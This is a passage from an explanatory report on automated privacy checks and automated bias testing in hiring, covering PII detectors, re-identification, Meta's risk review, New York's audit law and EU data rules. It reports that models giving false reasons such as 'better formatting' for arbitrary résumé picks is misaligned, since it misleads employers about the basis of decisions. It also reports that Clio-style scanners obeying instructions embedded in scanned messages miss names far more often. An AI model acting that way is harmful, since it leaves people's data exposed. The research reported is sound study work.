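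Presidio's recall was 75% on tutoring conversations but 7% on sensitive data in the multilingual test. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten datasets with 48 types of personal data and found that none of eight published systems reached an F1 of 0.14. Presidio scored highest, yet it found nothing for most types. The result is harsh on several of the systems, which were built to recognise names and places in general text, not bank details or passport numbers. But a company that installs one of these as a privacy scanner is also using it on data it wasn't built to find. A vendor's recall figure is of little use to a company unless the test data resembles its own.

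### Who the average leaves out

Suppose a company's files contain 10,000 names, of which 9,800 are common and 200 are rare. A detector that finds 98% of the common names and 68% of the rare ones has a high overall recall of 97.4%, but it leaves nearly a third of the people with rare names exposed.

The numbers are invented, but the gap is realistic for difficult names. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into short texts that could be about a person or a thing, such as a report of finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site. Across twelve language models, recall was 20–40% lower for these names than for popular American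 first names. Newer models generally missed fewer names but were no better at avoiding false alarms.

Pham and colleagues chose these names and sentences to be hard, so the results don't give the miss rate for an ordinary mailbox. They do show whose names the tools tend to miss. *Behind the Mask* (2022), an older study of commercial masking tools, found that they were worse at recognising names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. A privacy tool can therefore protect some groups less than others, even though it doesn't select people.

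Unlike pattern matchers, language models may also follow instructions in the text they are scanning for names, such as a user's request that a chatbot keep a certain word unchanged. Pham and colleagues tested this on Clio, the system Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing who took part. Clio was up to four times more likely to miss ambiguous names when messages contained such instructions.

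How well a tool works also depends on the language of the text. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that tools built on entity recognition often performed poorly in Spanish and Chinese, while language models performed well. Language models also performed best in all 25 languages in Vats and colleagues' test.

The missed details that are hardest to notice are indirect identifiers, which point to someone only in combination. Krčo and colleagues cite the finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Recall, the share of identifying details that a tool masks, counts every detail equally. A tool that masks nine of ten details therefore scores 90% whether it leaves the date of birth or the gender, even though leaving the date of birth protects the person's privacy much less.

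Krčo and colleagues measured the risk of re-identification by running twelve anonymisation tools on texts about artificial people, whose details followed US census data. A language model then guessed what the tools had removed. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough indirect ones to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people. The model succeeded in 44% of cases when the texts gave identifiers in their standard form, and in 69% when spellings or formats were unusual. Most tools barely reduced the risk from details that a text only implied. Microsoft's Azure service reduced the risk most, but often by deleting more than it needed to.

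These figures are for the US population, and a detail that is common in one country may be rare in another. For this reason, *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) adapts the same test to Malaysia.

Real documents carry this risk too. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that an AI agent with web search examined 1,250 interview transcripts and, in 53 of them, identified the interviewee or a small group of candidates, such as the people who wrote a particular paper. That is only about 4%, but a scanner that searches for names and phone numbers could pass all 53.

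### Redacting files for an access request

The GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, but the copy must not harm the rights of others. If an employee named Mark asks for his file, the employer has to find everything about him and hide other people's details. Software can search mailboxes for his name, address and staff number, gather the results, and propose redactions for a reviewer to check.

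The search misses messages that call Mark "the new guy in accounts". He can't know they exist, so he can't complain that they were left out. Redaction errors can reveal a colleague's private information to him or hide data he has a right to see.

None of the detectors above identifies whose personal data a sentence contains. "Priya told HR that Mark was often late" is about both Priya and Mark. Masking Priya's name may not protect her, because Mark can probably guess who reported him. The re-identification tests assume an attacker who has only the text and public facts, but someone reading their own personnel file also knows the people in it. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a tool can safely redact such a file, and the employer still needs someone who understands the relationships to read it.

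### Checking a product plan

In the simplest check of a product plan, the one used on the friend map, software matches questionnaire answers against fixed rules. The check is predictable, and anyone can trace a requirement, such as an opt-in screen, to the answer that triggered it, such as "precise location". But the software can't read a design document or recognise that "presence sharing" means location tracking.

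Language models can read the document, and researchers have tried combining them with rules to keep the result traceable. In *ContextLens* (2026), the model answers narrow questions about individual provisions and never judges overall compliance. Ordinary code then combines the answers. For example, it finds a breach if the case violates any of the GDPR's general principles. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) turns the regulation itself into a program that can run on the facts of a case.

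Test scores can make such systems look more reliable than they would be in practice. Of the 628 GDPR cases in the ContextLens test, 478 are violations, so a tool that always answered "prohibited" would be right 76% of the time. For one of its datasets, Code-as-Auditor also used GPT-5 to condense a regulator's decisions into short descriptions of the central legal points, so the relevant facts had already been picked out before the test began. A product team describing its friend map doesn't have that help and may not think to mention the users' ages.

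A plan also has to agree with what the company has promised its users. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared language models' labels with those in OPP-115, a set of privacy policies labelled by people. For passages about data a company collects itself, average precision was 81.8% and recall 70.9%. For passages about sharing data with others, the figures were 91.4% and 70.8%. The models outperformed older specialised tools on several tasks, but they missed nearly three in ten of the relevant items. If a model misses a promise never to share location data, a plan that breaks that promise passes the check.

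### Checking the code

Code is better evidence than a questionnaire because it determines what the product does. A common technique is to trace data from where it enters a program to where it leaves, and to raise an alert if, for example, a phone number reaches a log file.

It is harder to tell whether a flow is lawful. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) gives the example of a single line of code that reads a phone's device identifier. The same line might protect an account against theft or track its owner without consent. The code that requests consent may also be in a part of the program that the tool never examined.

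Ran and colleagues collected 1,951 violations from 15 Android projects and tested how well eleven methods could identify the GDPR article violated in each case. The language model Qwen2.5-72B ranked a correct article first 61.6% of the time on single lines of code, but only 2.7% of the time on whole files. The best method on whole files, an agent that could search the code and look up the law, reached only 17.4%. A rule-based program scored only 1.9% on single lines because many of its rules look for something missing from the wider code, such as a consent check. The best F1 score for listing every article that a piece of code violated was below 0.06.

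The results on files matter more than the 61.6% because they are closer to a real compliance check, but the test is still hard to apply to an ordinary company. More than half of the violations come from one program for secretly controlling other people's phones. Ran and colleagues chose to include such spyware because its violations are clear-cut. Every sample contains a violation, so the scores don't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag compliant code. The legal labels are also debatable. One published example labels missing documentation as a violation of Article 32, which is about security, although the GDPR's duty to keep records is in Article 30.

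Companies have more success checking their own specific requirements than checking the GDPR as a whole. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does this at WhatsApp. Teams there had written the same requirement in many ways, such as "do not log a pair of numbers" and "do not log sender and receiver numbers". A language model grouped the equivalent versions and proposed an existing automated check for each, and an engineer reviewed every proposal. The share of privacy requirements with an automated check rose from 15% to 53%.

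That figure measures coverage, not how many leaks the checks catch or how many false alarms they raise. Mao and colleagues give some indication of the proposals' quality by reporting that engineers accepted 290 batches, but only 108 of them without edits.

### What a rule can settle

The rule "Delete each position after 24 hours" suits an automated check because a program can compare the deletion setting with the 24-hour limit. For limits on access, someone lists the job roles that may see the data, and software compares the list with the actual permissions.

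A tool cannot answer other privacy questions by reading a setting. One is whether the friend map needs to track people continuously or could update only when they open the app. Another is whether the benefit of finding a friend in a café justifies the danger to someone whose former partner is still on their friends list. A third is whether users would expect their location to appear on the map after they have closed the app. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which depends on what alternatives exist and how much weight people give to competing interests.

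A language model can write a fluent paragraph on any of these questions, and the paragraph may be sensible, but it is hard to check. Two privacy lawyers can both understand the facts and still disagree about proportionality, so there is no agreed set of correct answers for calculating recall. The company also has to decide which risks it is willing to impose on its users, and somebody has to be accountable for that decision.

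Companies can turn a past judgement into a rule, and often should, because debating deletion periods afresh for every product would waste time. But the rule doesn't include the reasons for the judgement. Keeping data for twenty-four hours might be reasonable for a map of friends and far too long for an app that directs people to domestic violence shelters, yet a tool that checks only the deletion setting would pass both.

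### Drafting an impact assessment

To draft an impact assessment, software takes a description of the system and lists risks and measures to reduce them. In the earlier PIA-Bench results, the best of five small models found 42% of the risks that US agencies had documented. Those results came from fairly tidy material, because Zheng and colleagues kept only the 73 of 499 assessments in which they could cleanly separate the description of the system from the analysis of its risks.

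Some of the score also reflects generic privacy language. As a baseline, Zheng and colleagues matched each agency's risks with those from a different, randomly chosen assessment, and got an F1 of 0.18. The best model reached 0.40, so it had clearly used the description, but a list of standard privacy worries would have scored almost half as high.

All five models did better at proposing measures than at finding risks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that measures such as encryption and access limits recur in many assessments, whereas risks often depend on how a particular system works. A weak draft is therefore hard to spot, because it can contain a page of sound advice on encryption but omit that people have no way to correct a wrong record, the kind of risk the models missed most often.

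Zheng and colleagues also told the models to support each risk with a quotation from the system description. This helps a reviewer throw out invented risks by checking whether the quotation supports the claim. It doesn't help with risks that arise from something the description leaves out, and even a much stronger model would lack that information. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready to automate formal assessments.

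### When the questionnaire is wrong

Suppose the friend map shows only a person's district, so the team writes "approximate location" in the questionnaire. But the phone sends exact coordinates to the company's server, which works out the district. The engineer who filled in the form made an honest mistake because they were thinking of what users see.

The form lists the location as approximate, so the software doesn't apply the rule for precise location, which requires deletion after 24 hours. The drafting tool uses the same form and rates the danger of stalking as low. The code check looks for breaches of the listed requirements, which don't include deletion. If a specialist reviews the case, the summary on the screen also shows "approximate location". An auditor who later samples the closed case finds that the form, risk rating and list of requirements all agree.

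The documents' agreement doesn't confirm the answer, because they all repeat it from one source. Improving the later tools won't help, because even a perfect drafting tool would still assess the wrong product. A second AI model that checks the first would also agree if it read only the form. Separate evidence can reveal the error. For example, a scan might show that the app requests precise location from the phone, or a specialist might ask an engineer what the server receives.

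Software that fills in the form for the team can help if it draws on the code. If it copies answers from an earlier version of the product, an answer may be outdated, and the team has to notice the mistake in a form that already looks complete.

### Meta's Risk Review

Meta has combined these tools on a very large scale. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported from leaked internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve updates before they went out to billions of users. Under the new process, a team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks and those where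 the team wanted more feedback, but manual review would no longer be the default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. It gave Fortune a similar statement but neither confirmed nor denied the details, according to Burleigh (2025) in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy*. However, NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was considering automation in areas that included AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Some changes in these areas can be trivial, such as a new icon for parental controls. Whether Meta automates only low-risk cases therefore depends on how it identifies them, and a questionnaire is a weak basis for doing so.

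Meta gave a fuller defence on 10 June 2025 in IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution*, an interview with Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He explained that Meta had looked for the parts of its decisions that people could write down in advance, such as rules on deleting data. Software would apply those rules and pass the remaining issues to people. Sherman's account is compatible with much of NPR's report, because the people in control may be the ones who wrote the rules.

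Former employees doubted that product teams would use the new process well. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta responded that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. These audits could reveal careless answers if the auditors look beyond the form.

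EPIC objects to the technology itself, arguing that AI can't identify new risks because it reproduces patterns from its training, and that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of harmful product. The first claim is too strong. The models tested in PIA-Bench found documented risks from system descriptions alone and did much better than the random baseline, although most of those risks were of familiar kinds. The second claim doesn't apply to the written rules that Sherman described, but it does apply to another of Meta's tools. Mao and colleagues describe a WhatsApp assistant that retrieves approved privacy reviews so that teams can reuse their evidence. If one of those approvals was a mistake, the mistake can carry over to the next product.

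Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Protti explained the cuts by saying technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number of jobs cut at more than 100.

Protti's March 2026 account describes the automated process as already established. AI fills in documents, scans proposals and code for problems, and "in most cases" does a first pass on the company's tens of thousands of yearly reviews. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti also writes that experts are "double checking for accuracy", but doesn't specify whether they check every case or a sample. If they check every case, the process is similar to the old one with better documentation, but if they check only one in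 fifty, most products launch based on the software's assessment alone.

Protti says the programme finds problems faster and more accurately, but gives no figures. Meta has not published how many real risks the first pass misses, how many of its flags are false alarms, or how either rate varies between areas such as security and child safety. It also has not published what its audits found, how often experts change the software's result, or how the old human reviews performed on the same measures. Human reviewers also miss things, so without figures for the old reviews, neither the critics nor anyone else outside the company can tell whether the change has made users safer or less safe.

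The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has supervised Meta since a 2012 privacy agreement. Current and former employees told NPR that the agreement made product privacy reviews mandatory. Meta later paid $5 billion for violating it. According to Radical Compliance, the 2019 settlement set stricter expectations for privacy controls and requires independent audits every other year until 2039. The teams that lost staff in October 2025 appear to be the ones responsible for complying with the settlement.

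It is unclear from NPR's account whether a person must carry out the required reviews. If any documented review is enough, the order limits automation very little. It may also be unclear who would decide this. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

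The internal documents suggest the change may affect Europeans less. According to an announcement seen by NPR, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland will continue to make decisions about products and data in the EU. A feature could therefore get an instant decision for American users but need a separate decision from the Irish headquarters before it reaches users in France.

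## What an automated bias test can and cannot settle

A privacy tool can find a problem in a single file or setting, but bias usually becomes visible only when someone compares the results for many people. An automated bias test makes that comparison by taking a record of whom a system selected, sorting the people into groups, such as men and women, and calculating how much the results differ. The arithmetic is simple, and a computer can repeat it every day. But there are several reasonable ways to measure the difference, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

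### Several ways to compare two groups

Suppose an employer uses software to choose whom to interview, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The software selects 300 from group A and 210 from group B, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a statistical sign of possible indirect discrimination. The employer's software fails this test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US workplace discrimination laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

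The impact ratio does not account for whether the applicants could do the job. Suppose 400 people in group A and 280 in group B were qualified, and everyone the software selected was qualified. The true-positive rate, which is the share of qualified people the software selects (recall within each group), is 300 out of 400 for group A and 210 out of 280 for group B. Both equal 0.75, so the software passes a test that requires equal true-positive rates. Even software that selected every qualified person and nobody else would have an impact ratio of 280 to 400, or 0.70, and would fail the four-fifths rule.

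Another measure, calibration, is whether the same result means the same thing in both groups. Everyone selected from either group was qualified. But about 14% of the people rejected from group A were qualified (100 of 700), compared with about 9% of those rejected from group B (70 of 790). A rejection is therefore weaker evidence that an applicant is unqualified in group A than in group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
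|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% | Impact ratio of 0.70, below four-fifths |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 75% | Equal |
| Share of selected people who were qualified | 100% | 100% | Equal |
| Share of rejected people who were qualified | 14% | 9% | Unequal |

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes only the name on an application and runs the software again. If the result changes, the software responded to the name, because everything else stayed the same. The test wouldn't detect software that marks people down for living far from the office, even if most of those people belong to one group, because the tester doesn't change the address.

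True-positive rates and calibration also depend on who decided which applicants were qualified. Suppose 400 people in each group could do the job, but the managers who labelled the data recognised only 280 of those in group B. If the software selected 210 of those 280 and none of the other 120, its true-positive rate for group B would be 75% in the test but really about 53% (210 out of 400). The British medical school program described by Zuiderveen Borgesius had this kind of problem because its model of a good applicant came from biased selectors. The impact ratio doesn't need these labels, so it is useful when people don't trust them.

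### When the numbers are small

If an employer selects 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from another, the impact ratio is again 0.70, but the evidence is much weaker. Selecting one more person from the second group would raise the ratio to 0.80, which passes. If someone drew 17 of the 40 names at random, one group would get at least three more places than the other about half the time. In the larger example, drawing 510 of the 2,000 names at random would produce a gap of 90 or more places less than once in 100,000 draws.

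Dividing applicants into finer groups makes this problem worse, but it can also expose a gap that broader groups hide. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which contains New York City's rules for testing hiring software, gives an example with 2,571 applicants. The impact ratio for women is 0.979, and no racial or ethnic group is below 0.84. When the example combines sex with race, one of the fourteen groups, Native American or Alaska Native women, falls below four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.789. The software selected seven of the 17 women in that group. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been about 0.90.

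The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still report the group's selection rate. Excluding the ratio avoids alarming people over one applicant, but a small group can go unprotected year after year unless someone pools enough data to test it properly.

### Why someone has to choose the measure

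In the larger example, the software's error rates are equal because it rejects 25% of the qualified people in each group and selects no unqualified people from either, so it fails only on calibration. The employer could fix this by selecting 342 qualified people from group A instead of 300, which would make about 9% of the rejected people in each group qualified. But that would raise group A's true-positive rate to 86% while group B's stayed at 75%, and it would lower the impact ratio to 0.61.

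When groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people, software can avoid this conflict only if it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

The proof is short for a system that scores each person's chance of being qualified from 0 to 1. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *a* the average score of its qualified members, and *b* the average score of its unqualified members. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

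*p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Treating qualified people equally requires *a* to be the same in both groups, and treating unqualified people equally requires the same of *b*. But the equation can hold for two different values of *p* only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. The system would then have to give every qualified person the top score and every unqualified person the bottom one, which real hiring and credit systems don't come close to doing.

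Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most. A lender that sets interest rates from a score has good reason to want calibration, because otherwise one group pays more than its actual risk justifies. A qualified job applicant is more likely to care about the chance of being selected. The employer should choose before seeing the results, since anyone who calculates six measures can usually find one that looks good. Gerchick and colleagues describe a similar danger, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most flattering figures.

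### Whether fairness can be automated

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that no fixed test can decide whether a system breaks EU discrimination law. In indirect discrimination claims, courts decide case by case which two groups to compare, how large a gap must be, which evidence counts, and whether the organisation can justify the rule. The Court of Justice has not set a single numerical threshold such as the US four-fifths rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell consider much of this flexibility deliberate, because it lets courts respond to new kinds of unfairness. They conclude that software can't apply a standard that judges haven't fixed in advance.

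A bias test can give opposite results depending on which applicants it compares. Suppose a company receives applications for engineering jobs from 800 men and 200 women, and selects half of each group. For marketing jobs, 200 men and 800 women apply, and it selects a tenth of each group. Overall, the company selects 42% of men and 18% of women, an impact ratio of 0.43, although the ratio within each type of job is 1. The overall figure may be misleading if applicants freely chose the jobs, but if recruiters steered women towards marketing, comparing people only within each type of job would hide the discrimination.

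A fixed measure of bias lets an employer notice a gap between groups that no single applicant could have seen. Case-by-case judgement is little help to applicants who never learn they have a case. A fixed measure also lets a regulator compare two products or check whether one has become worse.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept much of this. They propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejected people with its share of accepted people within categories such as type of job. They want courts to receive consistent evidence but still interpret it themselves. This division of work is sensible because software can calculate both ratios for the company above, but a person has to find out how women came to apply for marketing.

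### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried the fixed approach with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

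For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers may use the scores very differently. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1, even if an employer interviews only the top 5% and all of them are men.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. It doesn't require employers to act when an audit suggests a disparate impact, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), although other discrimination laws still apply. The main pressure on employers was supposed to come from the publication of audit results.

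Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues then searched for audits over 18 months and found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software falls outside the law, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, which is what the title *Null Compliance* refers to.

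Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.80. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. The earlier study had found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.80. Both figures can be true because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53%. Both figures may be too favorable, since employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them.

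About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. A job applicant reading one of these audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

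The rules divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had interpreted the rules differently on which groups could serve as the comparison.

The most serious weakness was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example another 100 people applied without stating their group. If all 100 belonged to group B and the software rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 210 out of 1,100, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.64. If the software selected them all, the ratio would be 0.94. So missing data for about 5% of applicants could change the verdict.

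Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.80 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the others, 28% could still be below 0.80.

The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the right department. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the city received very few complaints and didn't check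 whether its complaints system was working. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence about how many employers complied.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It doesn't seem to plan changes to the test itself. The hiring rules are in the consumer protection chapter of the city's rules, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists changes to that chapter on matters such as hidden fees and funeral prices.

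### How more human involvement removes the audit

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

An employer that bases 50% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on a recruiter's rating and 20% on a written test needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, it doesn't need one, because the score no longer outweighs the recruiter's rating. The software may still give one group lower scores, and those scores may still determine who gets many of the jobs.

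Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, criticise this exemption because recruiters may be biased themselves or may follow a biased recommendation. They also fear that some of the worst discrimination will go unreported. The New York rule is based only on how much weight the software's output has, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR it matters whether the human involvement is meaningful.

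Newer state laws rely less on compulsory audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants about the tools and allows courts to consider an employer's bias testing as evidence in discrimination claims. The Washington Legal Foundation advises employers to test for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit. Because a court may read the results, employers have reason to test well but also to worry about what they will find.

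### Tests of language models on résumés

Independent tests of language models have produced mixed results. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They put different names on 554 real résumés, compared each résumé with job descriptions from nine occupations, and selected the closest 10%. White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men's names never did better than white men's.

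Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They used chat models to write pairs of résumés for real job adverts, so they knew whether one applicant was better or the two were equal, and then asked nine models to choose between them. When the models had to pick between equally qualified applicants, they generally picked White men least often. GPT-5's choices were close to even. For a sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

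Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for the bias found in earlier models. If so, an employer that tested an older model can't assume its replacement has the same bias, or even that the bias favours the same people.

Researchers also tested whether the models could recognise the better applicant. Claude Sonnet 4 did in 96% of pairs. When the résumés differed by only one qualification, the rates ranged from 44% to 93%, depending on the model and on which model had written the résumés. In most errors, the model refused to choose rather than picking the weaker applicant. When the applicants were equal, the models sometimes picked one even though they could decline, and gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" for résumés with similar formatting. A model that chose at random would have even selection rates but would be useless, so an employer needs to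 test accuracy as well as bias.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real applications, with names and other identifying details removed. The researchers compared the share of each group that scored above the median. Every model had an impact ratio below 0.80 for at least one combination of race and sex. GPT-4o scored men and women above the median at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 0.997, but its lowest ratio for race was 0.774. The margin of error for that figure was 0.071 either way, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.80.

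The best results came from Match Score, a hiring model made by Eightfold. Its lowest ratio was 0.957 for race and 0.906 for race and sex combined. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, so their comparison needs independent confirmation. They counted an applicant as successful if the employer had, for example, interviewed or hired them. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when making those choices, the model would look more accurate than it is.

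These studies also measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan kept the résumé constant and changed the name, so a gap shows that the name affected the result. Anzenberg and colleagues removed the names and compared different people, so a gap could come from unfair treatment of some detail in the résumé or from a real difference in qualifications. An employer that hides names from its software keeps them from affecting the result, but the software may still treat other résumé details unfairly.

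Asking a model about its opinions is a poor substitute for either test. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on opposing claims about the workplace in 12 languages, and all ten favoured female managers and older workers. That result doesn't show how they would rank a 58-year-old woman's résumé. Guey and colleagues also point out that a preference counts as bias only against some outside standard. Equality law provides one for sex and age, but not for a preference for remote work.

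### Testing for bias without invading privacy

An employer that doesn't know its applicants' ethnic origins can't calculate selection rates by ethnic origin. To test for discrimination, it has to collect information that discrimination law tries to keep out of its decisions and that a data breach would expose. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can usually compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

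Guessing people's ethnicity from their names avoids asking them, but it creates new sensitive data and can hide a gap in selection rates. Suppose the software puts one in five people from each group in the earlier example in the wrong group, whether or not they were selected. The apparent selection rates become 28.2% and 22.8%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81. The employer then passes the four-fifths rule only because the software misclassified people. New York City doesn't allow auditors to use inferred data.

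The EU's AI Act originally dealt with part of this conflict in Article 10(5), the subject of *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* by van Bekkum (2024). Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but a bank that bought a credit-scoring model couldn't rely on that provision to test how the model treated the bank's customers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The bank can now use the article, as can a public body that scores permit applications. Either may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to find or correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

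An organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
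- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity requirement and clearly defining when organisations could use the data, according to the National Law Review.

Some of the conditions make repeated testing harder. An employer that deletes the data after correcting a bias needs new data to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on access by other parties also complicates independent audits like New York's, because the employer can't simply send its records to an outside auditor.

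Article 4a gives organisations permission but doesn't require the newly covered ones to test for bias. The bank may ask customers about their ethnic origin for such a test, but it doesn't have to, and customers may refuse to answer. The AI Act, however, will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias once those duties apply.

### What people still have to decide

A bias test compares only the groups that someone chose to include. New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a tool could reject almost every disabled applicant and still produce perfect ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying contributed to this narrow scope. An employer can test more groups than the law requires, but it would then need more sensitive data and have fewer people in each group.

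The choice of measure should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how reliable the data are. If managers' past ratings are the only evidence of who was qualified, equal true-positive rates may mean only that the software matches biased managers' favorable ratings equally often for each group. The employer would learn more from the impact ratio and a careful review of some rejected applications.

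A gap may also be justified. Requiring fluent German will exclude more people from some groups than from others, and that may be reasonable for a job selling to German customers. If the customers all write in English, it probably isn't. Software can calculate how much of the gap comes from the language requirement, but someone who knows the job has to judge whether the requirement is necessary.

If the employer can't justify the gap, it has to decide what to change. A lower pass mark for group B would raise the impact ratio, but US law prohibits employers from using different pass marks by race or sex in employment tests, and in the EU this could be direct discrimination. In the worked example, better software wouldn't help, because even perfect software had a ratio of 0.70. The employer would have to look at why fewer people in group B counted as qualified. If the reason is a degree that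 the job doesn't need, the employer can change who counts as qualified by dropping the requirement, then run the test again.

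## How cases are chosen for human review

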